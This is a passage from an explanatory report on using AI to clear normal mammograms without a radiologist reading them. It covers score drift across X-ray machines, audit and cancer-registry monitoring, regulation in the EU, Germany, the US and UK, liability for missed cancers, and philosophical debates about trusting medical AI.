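That upgrade raised scores. In autonomous triage, it would have sent more scans to radiologists, which wastes time but does not hide cancers. A fall in scores is more dangerous. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) found very low scores on one type of machine in a Swiss programme. They ran a certified product on 22,673 stored mammograms from three types of machine and tried a single threshold of 23 on the product's scale of 0 to 100.

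| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Median score, all scans | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Scans below the threshold | 76.5% | 77.3% | 95.0% |
| Known cancers below the threshold | 7 of 74 | 2 of 21 | 12 of 35 |

Blum and colleagues were testing when the AI should flag a scan, and a cautious rule-out threshold would be lower. The pattern would still be dangerous. If a programme left every scan scoring below 23 unread, it would miss about one cancer per 1,300 unread Siemens scans and one per 460 unread Philips scans. The workload would also fall most on the Philips machines, so a manager who looked only at the hours saved might think the software was working best there.

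Lowering the threshold for the Philips machines helped only a little, as 8 of the 35 cancers were still below it. Blum and colleagues suspect that the software had too little training on images from these machines, and they advise programmes to consider not using AI on a machine where it performs poorly. The product was licensed for all three types of machine, and neither the programme nor its radiologists had known that it performed differently on them.

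Changes in the people screened can also shift the results. For instance, an influx of women attending for the first time changes both the share with cancer and the number of scans with no earlier images for comparison. Human readers in the London study had also become less likely to recall healthy women since the older scans were taken, so a comparison with past human performance would have been misleading too.

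A programme can watch for some of these changes directly. Each digital image has a hidden header that records the machine, software version and many settings, so a computer can report an upgrade from the first new image. But headers don't record everything that matters. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026) links image noise to weaker nodule detection, and links the filter used to build a CT image to unstable measurements, in ways the header does not reveal.

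The software's scores provide another early signal. If the software normally clears 60% of scans in a programme that screens 100,000 women a year, a rise to 64% would stand out from chance variation within about a week. At a single site that screens 20,000 women a year, it would take about a month. The signal is fast because every scan contributes to it, but it can't show whether the extra cleared scans contain cancers, and misses could rise without any change in the share cleared.

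### What can an audit see?

Radiologists could look for missed cancers by reading a random sample of the cleared scans, but in the invented programme a 5% sample would be too small to show that a fault had doubled the number missed. The sample would cover 3,000 of the 60,000 unread scans. It would contain about one cancer if there were 18 among the 60,000 and about two if there were 36, a difference that could not be told from chance.

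The table shows how well several kinds of check would detect that doubling. It assumes that the programme raises an alarm when the count reaches a fixed number, and that the check finds every cancer in the scans it covers.

| Check | Cancers expected normally | Cancers expected after a doubling | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% audit | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3 | 6% | 27% |
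| Audit of 3,000 higher-scoring unread scans | 3 | 6 | 6 | 8% | 55% |
| Random 50% audit | 9 | 18 | 15 | 4% | 79% |
| Cancer registry, all 60,000 scans | 18 | 36 | 27 | 3% | 95% |

To detect the doubling about four times in five, radiologists would have to read half the scans that the software was supposed to spare them. A country with ten times as many unread scans could have the same chance of detecting it by auditing 5% of them and pooling the results from all its sites, but a fault at one site would then not show in the pooled results.

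The second row shows the benefit of weighting an audit towards scans that score just below the threshold. It assumes that the highest-scoring fifth of the unread scans contains 12 of the 18 cancers. Radiologists read the same number of scans as in the random 5% audit but find more cancers. However, this design leaves out the scans with the lowest scores. If a new image format caused the software to give obvious cancers a score near zero, only a random sample could detect the error, so a programme would benefit from dividing its audit between random and weighted sampling.

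All the audits would perform worse in practice than in the table, because radiologists miss cancers too. If they found 61% of the cancers in the sample, as American radiologists did among low-scoring scans, the random 5% audit would detect the doubling only about 10% of the time. Auditors who know that the software has cleared every scan in front of them may find even fewer. To counter this, a programme could mix the audit scans into ordinary reading lists without marking them.

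A small random audit is still worth doing because it is good at detecting common faults. One radiologist can read 3,000 mammograms in about 21 hours. If 2% of the cleared scans were badly positioned, for example, a sample of that size would contain about 60 of them.

### Waiting for the cancer registry

A cancer registry records the cancers diagnosed in a population, whichever hospital finds them. By matching registry records to its own, a programme can count the cancers that appear after a cleared scan. The invented programme would eventually count about 36 instead of 18. Some of these cancers would cause symptoms between screens and the next screen would detect others, so the full count would take two or three years. If the programme cleared 60,000 scans a year, the fault would cause about 18 more missed cancers in each year of waiting.

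The registry count also includes tumours that were absent or not visible on the day of the scan. The French study of second readings found 0.47 interval cancers per 1,000 low-risk mammograms, which would mean about 28 after 60,000 scans. If these were added to the others, the registry would record 46 cancers in normal times and 64 after the doubling. With an alarm set at 58, the chance of detecting the fault would fall from 95% to about 80%. Radiologists can review the cleared scans to see which cancers were visible, but that takes more time and judgement.

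A programme needs to check its records for missing cancers. Kelly and colleagues found that local databases could be missing some interval cancers, so they added known cases until each service matched its nationally reported rate. Relying on incomplete local records would make the software look safer than it was.

A programme can shorten the wait by counting only cancers diagnosed within one year of a normal mammogram, as Blum and colleagues did. These cancers are more likely than later ones to have been missed at screening. The count would be smaller, but it would be available a year or two sooner.

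Cancers that radiologists find in the remaining scans provide an even faster signal. The invented programme finds several hundred of these a year, and most are confirmed soon after screening. If their scores began to fall towards the threshold, more cancers would probably be falling below it too. Checking these scores would have drawn attention to the Philips machines, where the cancers found had a median score of 28, compared with about 75 on other machines.

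Small groups of women are the hardest to monitor. Kelly and colleagues estimate that comparing AI with human readers to within five percentage points takes 150–200 cancers found at screening in each group, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. If 3% of cancers scored below a rule-out threshold, only six of 200 would be on scans that no one read. The software could miss twice as many in one ethnic group for years before the programme had enough data to detect it.

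### When should a programme stop?

A programme should decide in advance which limits, if crossed, will make it stop leaving scans unread. Otherwise, the people interpreting a worrying number will be the same ones who would have to find extra radiologists. Vara's monitoring system, described earlier, applies such limits automatically.

A new machine or an update to its software justifies sending that machine's scans back to radiologists until someone has checked the scores, since evidence of harm would take years to appear. An update to the AI calls for a new test on stored scans and perhaps another silent run. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, notes that manufacturers update these products regularly. If the share of scans cleared changes suddenly, the affected site should also return to full reading. A rise in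 missed cancers is the most serious signal but also the slowest and noisiest, so a programme should not rely on it alone to decide when to stop.

Someone must be responsible for noticing each change. Mackenzie and colleagues divide that responsibility among the AI supplier, the manufacturer of the mammography machine, the screening unit and the medical physicists who test the equipment. In the department whose 14 years of records they studied, physicists typically tested each system every six months. A programme that learned of upgrades only from those visits could spend months using the wrong threshold to decide which scans go unread.

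Stopping also requires spare staff. In the invented programme, having two radiologists read each of the 60,000 scans, at 25 seconds per reading, would add about 16 hours of work a week. The radiologists would also need to reread the scans cleared since the fault began. If the fault were discovered after a month, they would have about 5,000 scans to reread, which would take about 70 hours. They could identify which scans to reopen only if the programme had stored the score, threshold and software version for each one.

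### Smears and retinal photographs

Two other kinds of screening already use machines to clear normal results. In AuntMinnie, Connie Lehman, a professor of radiology at Harvard Medical School, cites both as precedents and points out that quality assurance programmes supported the change.

The first machines to read cervical smears re-examined slides that people had already screened. The FDA approved two, PAPNET and AutoPap, for this use in the 1990s. It did not approve AutoPap to screen slides first until 1998, as *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* recounts. Other systems kept a person involved. *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cancer Screening and Diagnosis* describes one that selects the 22 most suspicious areas of a slide. If any of them contain abnormal cells, a technician examines the whole slide.

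Laboratories also have long experience of checking negative results. *The status of cervical cytology in Swaziland, Southern Africa* describes a laboratory that tried to re-examine either a random 10% of its negative slides in full or all of them quickly, but severe staff shortages sometimes prevented this. Breast programmes that adopt autonomous triage because they lack radiologists could have the same difficulty with audits.

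*Inclusion of HPV testing in routine cervical cancer screening* describes a German study of more than 8,000 women. A random 5% of those who tested negative on both a smear and an HPV test were invited to have a colposcopy, a direct examination of the cervix under magnification. Colposcopy could reveal disease that both tests had missed, whereas a second look at the same slide can only find what is visible on it. A breast screening programme could similarly offer MRI to a sample of women with cleared mammograms. This would find cancers that no radiologist could see on the mammogram, but with one cancer in every 3,300 cleared scans, thousands of women would need an MRI to reveal even a few.

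Retinal screening is easier to audit. In 2018 the FDA approved IDx-DR, which diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor, according to *Use of artificial intelligence in ophthalmology*. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied another system after it had screened more than 600,000 patients. In a random sample of 4,537, they found that it had detected 97.0% of severe cases. It had graded the other severe cases as moderate, so none of those patients had been told that their eyes were healthy.

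A sample of that size was enough because specialists can see the disease in the photograph. A random sample of 4,537 cleared mammograms from the invented programme would contain one or two cancers, and radiologists might not see them. Brant and colleagues recommend monitoring every automated system after launch and publishing its results. To follow that advice, breast programmes will need registry data as well as a second look at the images.

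### Decision support needs monitoring too

A radiologist who reads every scan is not well placed to notice that the software's scores have drifted, because she sees one woman at a time, often in a list that mixes images from several machines. Blum and colleagues warn that she could dismiss a suspicious finding because of its low score if she doesn't know that the software gives low scores to most scans from that machine. Double reading gives little protection if both radiologists see the same misleading score.

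Lehman raises a related concern that, when software only sorts scans, radiologists might over time barely look at those rated low-risk. The programme would then in effect have autonomous triage, but without a tested threshold or an audit of the cleared scans. It could watch for this by comparing how long radiologists spend on low-rated scans before and after the software arrives.

Programmes that use decision support therefore need most of the same checks, including local validation, reports of machine upgrades and registry linkage. They also need to record how the AI affects people's decisions. Where radiologists enter an opinion before they see the AI's output, the programme can count how many of their later changes turn out to be wrong.

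Human readers need such checks even without AI. When the screening programme in New South Wales, Australia, replaced film with digital mammography, the overall recall rate barely changed, from 58.6 to 59.8 per 1,000 screens. But *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography* shows that recalls rose from 102 to 130 per 1,000 at first screens and fell slightly at later ones. A programme that monitored only the overall rate would have missed a large increase in false alarms among women attending for the first time.

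## Who may leave a scan unread, and who answers for a missed cancer?

A programme that passes every check described so far may still have no legal right to leave a mammogram unread. Separate rules govern the sale of medical software, the use of X-rays on healthy people and the running of screening programmes, and permission under one set of rules does not give permission under the others.

### What a class IIb certificate permits

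The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs a diagnosis in class IIa by default, in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage someone's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Which description best fits a missed cancer is debatable. For a class IIb device, a notified body examines the maker's quality system and technical evidence. The maker can then sell the device throughout the EU for the intended purpose it has declared.

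The device class does not show whether a human reads the scan. *Vertrauenswürdige KI im Gesundheitswesen* (trustworthy AI in health care; Colbert, Druga and colleagues, 2026) describes Vara's decision support software as class IIb too. Vara's September 2026 certificate extended the intended purpose to include reporting some mammograms without a reader. A clinic that used ordinary decision support software to clear scans unread would be going beyond the software's intended purpose, and would find it hard to hold the maker responsible for a missed cancer.

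The certificate does not oblige any country to let its screening programme use the software this way. Under Article 1, the Regulation does not affect national law on the organisation and delivery of health care.

### Why Germany still requires two readers

Radiation protection law is an obstacle to leaving scans unread in Germany, Vara's home market. A mammogram exposes a healthy woman to X-rays, and the environment ministry's breast screening ordinance (Bundesumweltministerium, *Brustkrebs-Früherkennungs-Verordnung*, 2018) allows this only if the programme guarantees, among other safeguards, that two qualified people read each mammogram independently. Each must read the mammograms of at least 5,000 women a year, or 3,000 in their first year of screening work. If either reader is in their first year, a third person must also read the scan.

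The ordinance makes the reading a condition of the X-ray, so a programme that planned to leave mammograms unread would not be allowed to take them.

The Federal Joint Committee, which decides what statutory health insurance covers, also requires the two readers to be physicians and forbids either from knowing the other's finding (G-BA, 2026). It puts a named physician in charge of each regional screening unit, who is responsible for the consensus conference and for the result each woman receives, normally within seven working days.

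German screening units therefore can't use autonomous triage until both sets of rules change, which could take a long time. In G-BA's *Stellungnahme der unparteiischen Mitglieder des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses* (2025), a formal opinion on changes to the ordinance, the committee's three impartial members expected that even adding AI to double reading would go through a full scientific assessment if it passed a preliminary review. They also thought that letting a doctor supervise the X-ray remotely might alter the core features of the screening method. On that view, removing both readers would alter them far more.

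The rules are looser outside screening. Schleswig-Holstein runs a separate programme for women referred for breast diagnosis, and its radiologists have been able to use AI since July 2025. According to *Künftig wirft auch die KI einen Blick darauf* (Werner, 2025), the programme can drop the second physician's reading if the AI and the first radiologist both find nothing, so at least one physician still reads every scan.

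### What Article 14 requires of an overseer

The EU's AI Act treats a medical device that relies on AI as high-risk if a notified body must assess it, which includes class IIb software. Under Article 14, the maker must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it and notice when it behaves abnormally
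- stay aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in a particular situation not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Vara says that its monitoring system, ATMON, satisfies the Act, and it describes the requirement as a human "on the loop". The phrase is not in Article 14. It usually means someone who watches a system and can step in, rather than someone who approves each decision.

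The wording of Article 14 gives Vara some support. Oversight must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, so the Act allows for systems that act with some independence. It requires people to confirm individual outputs only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers did not write a similar rule for medical results.

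The power to override an output in a particular situation is harder to provide. ATMON can return a whole site to human reading, which seems a good way to stop the system, but if the software has wrongly cleared one woman's scan and everything else looks normal, nobody has a reason to open that scan and override the result. A programme could partly address this by letting staff send any scan to a radiologist, for example because a woman mentions a lump, and by correcting results after an audit. With those additions, system-level oversight could plausibly satisfy Article 14, although a court might read the power to override more strictly.

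No court or notified body has yet had to settle this for medical devices, because Article 14 does not apply to them until 2 August 2028. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the date from 2 August 2027. Vara received its certificate under the Medical Device Regulation almost two years before Article 14 takes effect for medical devices, so its claim to satisfy the Act is an interpretation of a requirement that does not yet apply.

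Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and it sets stricter conditions for those based on health data. A normal screening result issued by AI alone is arguably such a decision, because it ends the search for cancer until the next round. A programme might therefore need each woman's explicit consent, or a specific law with safeguards.

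### American law requires a physician for every mammogram

In the United States, the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 and the FDA's regulations require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, so no scan may go unread. To stay qualified, a physician must interpret at least 960 mammograms every two years. Her name must appear on the report, and the clinic must audit its results at least once a year, both overall and for each physician. The FDA could not remove the physician requirement just by clearing a new product.

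In its existing categories for radiology AI, the FDA also assumes that a radiologist reads the scan. The table is based on the descriptions in Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, and in the federal rules.

| Category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Detection (CADe) | Marks suspicious areas |
| Diagnosis (CADx) | Scores a finding that the user has picked out |
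| Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | Marks suspicious areas and scores them |
| Triage (CADt) | Flags scans for earlier reading, without marking any area |

All four are in class II, the FDA's middle category of risk. Ridley's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* quotes the FDA's statement that detection software "is not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist". The American triage category covers only what this comparison calls prioritisation. Software that reported scans as normal by itself would fit none of the four, so its maker would probably need the FDA to create a new category or approve it individually.

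The FDA's May 2026 clearance of MammoSightAI for triage is narrow. The software tags suspicious mammograms so that a radiologist can read them earlier, and leaves the others untagged. According to the clearance documents in Innolitics' *MammoSightAI* (2026), the "interpreting radiologist is responsible for reviewing each exam", tagged or not.

In a test on 1,019 mammograms, MammoSightAI had a sensitivity of 89.8%, so it failed to tag about one cancer in ten. That may be acceptable when an untagged scan only waits longer for a radiologist. But if a programme screened 100,000 women, 600 of them with cancer, and left the untagged scans unread, it would miss about 61 of the cancers. Clearance for prioritisation is therefore not evidence that software is safe for autonomous triage.

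### Why the FDA refused to relax its review

Most radiology AI reaches the American market through 510(k), a procedure in which a company shows the FDA that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025. That October, Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt four categories of these devices from 510(k) review. The exemption would have let a company that already had one suitable clearance sell further products without this review, as long as it trained users and monitored performance.

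The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. According to Carey, the agency replied that one clearance does not show that a company can develop the next product well. Over several years, it had put on hold every submission it eventually cleared under one product code, each time partly because of problems with performance testing or results. Many of the companies behind those submissions already had an authorised product. The FDA suggested that companies instead ask it to approve planned software changes in advance.

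The petition had also argued that radiologists would readily notice unsafe changes by looking at the images. The FDA disagreed, because a patient's true diagnosis may not be known until after the software has contributed to a mistake. If software marks a suspicious area on a screening mammogram, the radiologist may need a biopsy to find out whether the mark is right.

The point is even stronger for missed cancers, because nobody takes a biopsy after a normal result. The FDA was also considering only software that works alongside a radiologist. If it doubts that radiologists can see such errors, it is unlikely to accept less evidence for software that works without one.

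Before the decision, the FDA received more than 45 comments, most opposed to the petition. The American College of Radiology's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2026) listed conditions the FDA should impose if it granted the petition, without endorsing or flatly rejecting it. The College wanted the main users to be people who could interpret the images without the software. It also wanted makers to take part in an independent national registry that compares how their products perform at different sites.

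The College's members worried that the exemption would shift responsibility for safety from the regulator and the manufacturer to clinics. American clinics are not paid specifically to test or monitor AI, and the College expects that most practices, particularly small ones, would have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances. Members were also unsure how courts would treat a doctor who used an exempted product.

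The College considers the FDA's existing database of device problems inadequate for AI because it depends on people reporting them. A radiologist who disagrees with the software usually writes her own conclusion in the scan report without reporting the disagreement to the FDA. If autonomous triage left a scan unread, there would be no disagreement to report, so a registry would have to collect the software's results automatically and link them to later diagnoses.

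### Who decides in the United Kingdom?

In the United Kingdom, ministers in the four nations decide screening policy on the advice of the National Screening Committee, which has not recommended AI for routine reading of mammograms. In a 2021 evidence review for the committee, Freeman and colleagues found that 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist. Newer software did much better in the trials described earlier, but the UK's breast screening programmes still use AI only in research and evaluations such as EDITH, where a human expert reads every image. England's lung programme also requires a radiologist to read each scan.

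Great Britain still accepts CE-marked devices, so a company could sell autonomous triage software there before any programme had permission to use it. As in Germany, radiation rules would also matter. British regulations require an employer to ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of each medical X-ray, and they assign such duties to people the employer has authorised. A programme that left scans unread would have to show that an AI score met this requirement, or ministers would have to change the regulations.

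### How courts might treat three missed cancers

Suppose three women have similar cancers and all receive a normal result. The AI flagged the first woman's cancer, but the radiologist overruled it. The AI flagged nothing on the second woman's scan, and the radiologist agreed. Nobody read the third woman's scan.

Under American malpractice law, the first two women's cases depend mainly on whether the radiologist was as careful as a competent colleague would have been. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, explain that a doctor is generally liable only if she falls below this standard of care and the patient is harmed as a result. Wrong advice from the AI is therefore no excuse if a competent radiologist would have seen the cancer, and overruling correct advice is not negligent in itself.

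Jurors may judge these cases differently. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors. Each read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality.

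| | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it and the radiologist did not | 72.9% | 78.7% |

When the radiologist overruled a correct AI, the share of people who sided with the patient was 17 percentage points higher for the bleed and 14 points higher for the cancer than when she used no AI. Agreeing with a wrong AI gave her no significant protection, so using AI carried a legal risk with little legal benefit.

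This could make radiologists reluctant to dismiss the AI's warnings. An American clinic with the same results as GEMINI, the Scottish evaluation described earlier, would have nearly 1,300 records of doctors overruling the software. If one of those women later developed cancer, her lawyer could show the jury the warning. Recalling more women would be legally safer for doctors but cause many false alarms. In the juror experiment, people were more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong, particularly in the brain bleed case. Clinics therefore have a reason to track how often their own AI raises false alarms.

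The order of reading also affects blame. *Radiologist–AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* (2026), a later experiment by the same group, described a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. About 75% of participants thought she had failed in her duty if she had read the scan once, with the AI's result available, compared with 53% if she had read it without the AI and then again with it. In Pesapane's experiment, however, reading the scan before seeing the AI's result did little to stop radiologists from following wrong advice, so the order that best protects them in court may do little for patients.

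These participants read short written cases, without expert witnesses or discussion with other jurors, so the percentages do not predict actual verdicts. They also do not apply directly to Germany or England, where judges decide such claims.

German courts distinguish between misinterpreting a finding and failing to obtain one, according to *Befunderhebungsfehler des Radiologen im Mammographie-Screening*, an article on recent court decisions. They treat the first, a diagnostic error, relatively leniently. If a doctor fails to obtain a finding that she should have obtained, then under certain conditions the court presumes that the failure caused the patient's harm, and the doctor must prove that it did not.

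Neither description clearly fits the third woman. Because the image exists, a programme could argue that it obtained the finding and the software misinterpreted it. Her lawyer could answer that a mammogram becomes a medical finding only when someone reads it, and that the programme chose not to have it read. The lawyer's argument seems stronger while German law requires two readers. In the United States, a clinic that left a mammogram unread would also have to explain why it broke federal law, however accurate the software was.

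If the law did allow autonomous triage, the claim would be harder to win. The woman could sue the software's maker under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive makes clear that software counts as a product, and it allows people to claim for harm from a defect without proving negligence. But software can miss a cancer without being defective. The invented programme described earlier clears 60,000 scans a year and would be expected to miss 18 cancers among them. If the maker had disclosed that rate and the software did not exceed it, a court might find no defect.

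A woman whose cancer was missed could also sue the programme for setting a careless threshold or ignoring a warning sign, but it might have done neither. Radiologists would have found about 11 of the 18 cancers. The women with those cancers would have the strongest sense of injustice, and possibly no one to hold liable. If a human had read their scans, they could at least have argued that the reader should have seen the tumour.

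Any claim would depend on records that the woman does not hold, such as the AI's score for her scan. Colbert and colleagues note that, outside its published study, Vara evaluates its software internally, with no independent audit trail. Under the new directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses, but this helps only if someone kept the records.

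### Should one clinician be responsible for unread scans?

A programme could make a named clinician responsible for every scan the software clears. A woman whose cancer was missed would then know whom to ask for an explanation, and the clinician would have a strong personal reason to check the threshold, the audits and the machine upgrades. If responsibility were divided among the maker, the hospital and the programme, each could assume that another was checking.

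In Germany, the physician in charge of a screening unit is already responsible for the results it sends out, even if two colleagues read a scan as normal and she never saw it. Autonomous triage would extend that arrangement. But she can now rely on two physicians who are trained and accountable for their own work. If software replaced them, she would be the only doctor answerable for the result.

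The clinician responsible for the 60,000 unread scans would also answer for far more missed cancers than an ordinary reader. She would answer for 18, while a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year, of which 0.6% show cancer, would miss about five if she had the sensitivity of the American radiologists described earlier. The clinician could not have caught any particular one of the 18 without opening the scan, and if she feared being sued, she might insist on opening so many scans that the programme saved little work.

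The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. The person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The American College of Radiology makes a similar complaint that clinics would take on responsibility without the money or information to carry it out.

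A narrower role would avoid much of this problem. The named clinician would be responsible for what she can control, such as approving the threshold, acting on audits and stopping the software when a limit is crossed. She would need the authority to stop it even if the programme then had to find more radiologists. The maker would remain liable for defects, and the programme for understaffing or for ignoring her advice.

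That would still leave a woman without compensation if the software missed her cancer but everyone had done their job and its miss rate was as expected. Sweden's patient insurance is a partial model because it can compensate patients for some missed diagnoses without proof that a particular doctor was negligent. The test is whether an experienced specialist would have recognised the signs. Applied to unread scans, it would cover roughly the 11 women whose cancers a radiologist would have found. A programme could pay them from the money it saves on reading, once someone had reviewed their scans to identify them.

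## What must clinicians, programmes and the people screened trust?

Compensation can help a woman only after someone has missed her cancer. Before that, she has to decide whether to come for a mammogram, and she cannot judge how well anyone will read it. She depends on other people, who depend partly on software. Philosophers treat depending on people and depending on software as different kinds of dependence.

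### Relying and trusting

In *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier (1986) distinguishes trusting someone from merely relying on them. For her, trust is reliance on another person's good will. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he did not keep his habits for their sake. Someone who trusts lets another person look after something she values, with some freedom to decide how. This gives that person a chance to harm it, which would betray her and not just disappoint her.

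According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them. A screening programme can monitor and constrain its software, so it doesn't need to trust it. Women who attend screening can't monitor the programme, so they have to trust it.

Engineers use the words differently. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude that people can have towards a machine, and reliance as the behaviour that may follow. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted their navigation system too much. They failed to step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill workers trusted automated controllers too little and rejected ones that might have helped them. Reliance is likewise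 calibrated when it matches the machine's actual reliability.

Lee and See add that people need to recognise when the same system is performing well and when it is performing badly. A radiologist in the Swiss programme described earlier could have had a fair opinion of the software overall and still used it badly if she didn't know that a low score meant much less on a Philips machine than on a Siemens one.

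### Can a patient trust medical AI?

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that patients can rely on AI but can't trust it. On some accounts, including Baier's, trust requires the other party to have good will or to take your interests into account because they are yours. Software has no motives, so it can't do either. On other accounts, trusting someone means holding that they ought to do what you are counting on them to do, and blaming them if they don't. If software makes a fatal misdiagnosis, people blame the designers, the clinician or the hospital, not the software.

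Hatherley doesn't think this matters much while AI remains a tool like a stethoscope, because patients still trust the doctor who interprets it. He worries that if AI becomes more accurate than doctors, doctors will have to defer to it and patients will depend on something that cannot care about them.

Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, in effect dismisses Hatherley's complaint as unimportant, comparing it to criticising a vintage sports car for not loving you back. He thinks patients mostly care whether the software is accurate and consistent, and that doctors should follow it if it reliably outperforms them.

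Mainz's reply is strong when applied to the reading of mammograms, because most women never meet the radiologists who read theirs and so have little personal relationship to lose. But a woman can't check for herself whether the software is reliable. Someone has to test it, tell her the result honestly and act if the result changes. Even if neither competence nor good will is required of the software, she is counting on those people for both.

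Hatherley deliberately leaves trust in institutions aside, so his argument does not settle whether a programme can deserve trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers apply the concept of trust to institutions and governments. A programme may not have good will as a person does, but the people who run it can have duties to the women they invite and can fail to meet them.

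### Is reliability enough without an explanation?

No one can trace in detail how a large neural network turns a mammogram into a score. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that doctors can still be justified in believing the output. Their theory, computational reliabilism, holds that a result deserves belief if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They describe four kinds of evidence for this:

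- tests against known answers and real data
- checks that results reflect the core features of the model and not some quirk of its design
- a record of past successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

They also doubt that explanations would provide a better basis for trust. If a second program produces a heatmap to show what influenced the first, the radiologist needs a reason to believe the heatmap, and the second program may be just as opaque.

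The theory suits autonomous triage well, because a programme that leaves scans unread has little besides such evidence to rely on. The evidence can come from silent runs, audits, cancer registries and thresholds tested on new scans. Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning across the sciences and argues that an algorithm's reliability depends partly on how people use and maintain it. A programme that stopped checking for new X-ray machines would therefore weaken its justification for relying on the software, even if the software stayed the same.

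Software can be reliable for one group and unreliable for another. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that comparing AI with doctors across a whole population, in one community, or among patients with a particular disease can give different answers, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one of them. In AITIC, the AI missed cancers about five times as often in the tomosynthesis scans it cleared as in the ordinary mammograms it cleared, so a woman who has just had tomosynthesis has good reason not to rely on the overall figure. She also belongs to an age group, an ethnic group and a breast-density group, and the programme may have too few cancers in some of these to estimate the AI's reliability usefully.

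A programme can answer part of this objection by setting separate thresholds for different types of scan and by having radiologists read the scans of any group it knows little about. This would save less time, but the programme would rely on the software only where it had evidence.

Software updates raise a similar problem, which Hatherley calls update opacity. Users can't see why the new version gives a different result from the old one for the same image. People learn through use when to accept a system's advice, and he cites research in which updates disrupted what they had learned and made human–AI teams perform worse until the users adjusted. Autonomous triage has no user who could adjust, but a programme could test each new version on stored scans with known cancers and reject it if it clears any that the old version would have sent to a radiologist.

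Human experts change their minds too, sometimes without telling anyone. Hatherley replies that a doctor can answer questions about why she now decides differently, and that one doctor affects far fewer people than a widely used program.

Durán and Jongsma want people to stay involved in each decision, even when the software is reliable. They imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in premature babies. Doctors who accept its prediction can still act differently. Some would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

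Taken literally, this rules out autonomous triage. But the argument is weaker for screening than for treatment. When programmes decide how readily to recall women, they already judge how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer, and they do so once for everybody rather than asking each woman. They could do the same when they set a rule-out threshold, although the people screened would then need some say in it.

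### Who depends on whom?

| | Decision support | Autonomous triage |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Relies on the AI scan by scan and can compare its output with the image | Relies on the AI to have cleared the right scans, which she never sees |
| Programme | Relies on radiologists to correct the AI | Relies on tests, audits and registry counts |
| Person screened | Trusts the radiologists who read her scan and the programme that organises them | Trusts the people who choose, check and answer for the software |

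In practice, the two columns differ less than they appear to. Women have never been able to check a human reading, and may be wrong about who does it. Serbia's programme calls for two independent readings, with a third radiologist if they differ. Jovanović, Vukićević and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* (2026) that a radiologist from a small town said her hospital reads each mammogram only once, usually at night and often on a Sunday. Women screened there may be trusting that their mammograms are read twice when they are not.

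Radiologists are also limited in how well they can check the AI, because only a biopsy can show whether some marks are cancer, and automation bias weakens the check further. In the invented programme described earlier, radiologists would find about 11 cancers in the 60,000 scans that the software clears, so a human reading protects about one in every 5,500 of these women. The reading matters a great deal to that woman, but the difference between having a doctor look and having nobody look is much smaller than it might sound.

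Other differences would remain even if the software missed no more cancers than radiologists do. A radiologist has a duty to the woman whose scan she reads and can later explain what she saw. If she reads poorly for a week, her errors are largely limited to the scans she reads that week, and a second reader may catch some of them, but a fault in the software can affect every site that uses it on the same day.

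Baier's distinction helps identify breaches of trust. If the software misses a woman's cancer but its overall miss rate matches the one the programme published, she has reason to be bitterly disappointed, but nobody has necessarily betrayed her. If managers knew an upgrade had shifted the scores and still let the software clear scans because they were short of radiologists, they would have betrayed her and everyone else whose scan went unread during that time.

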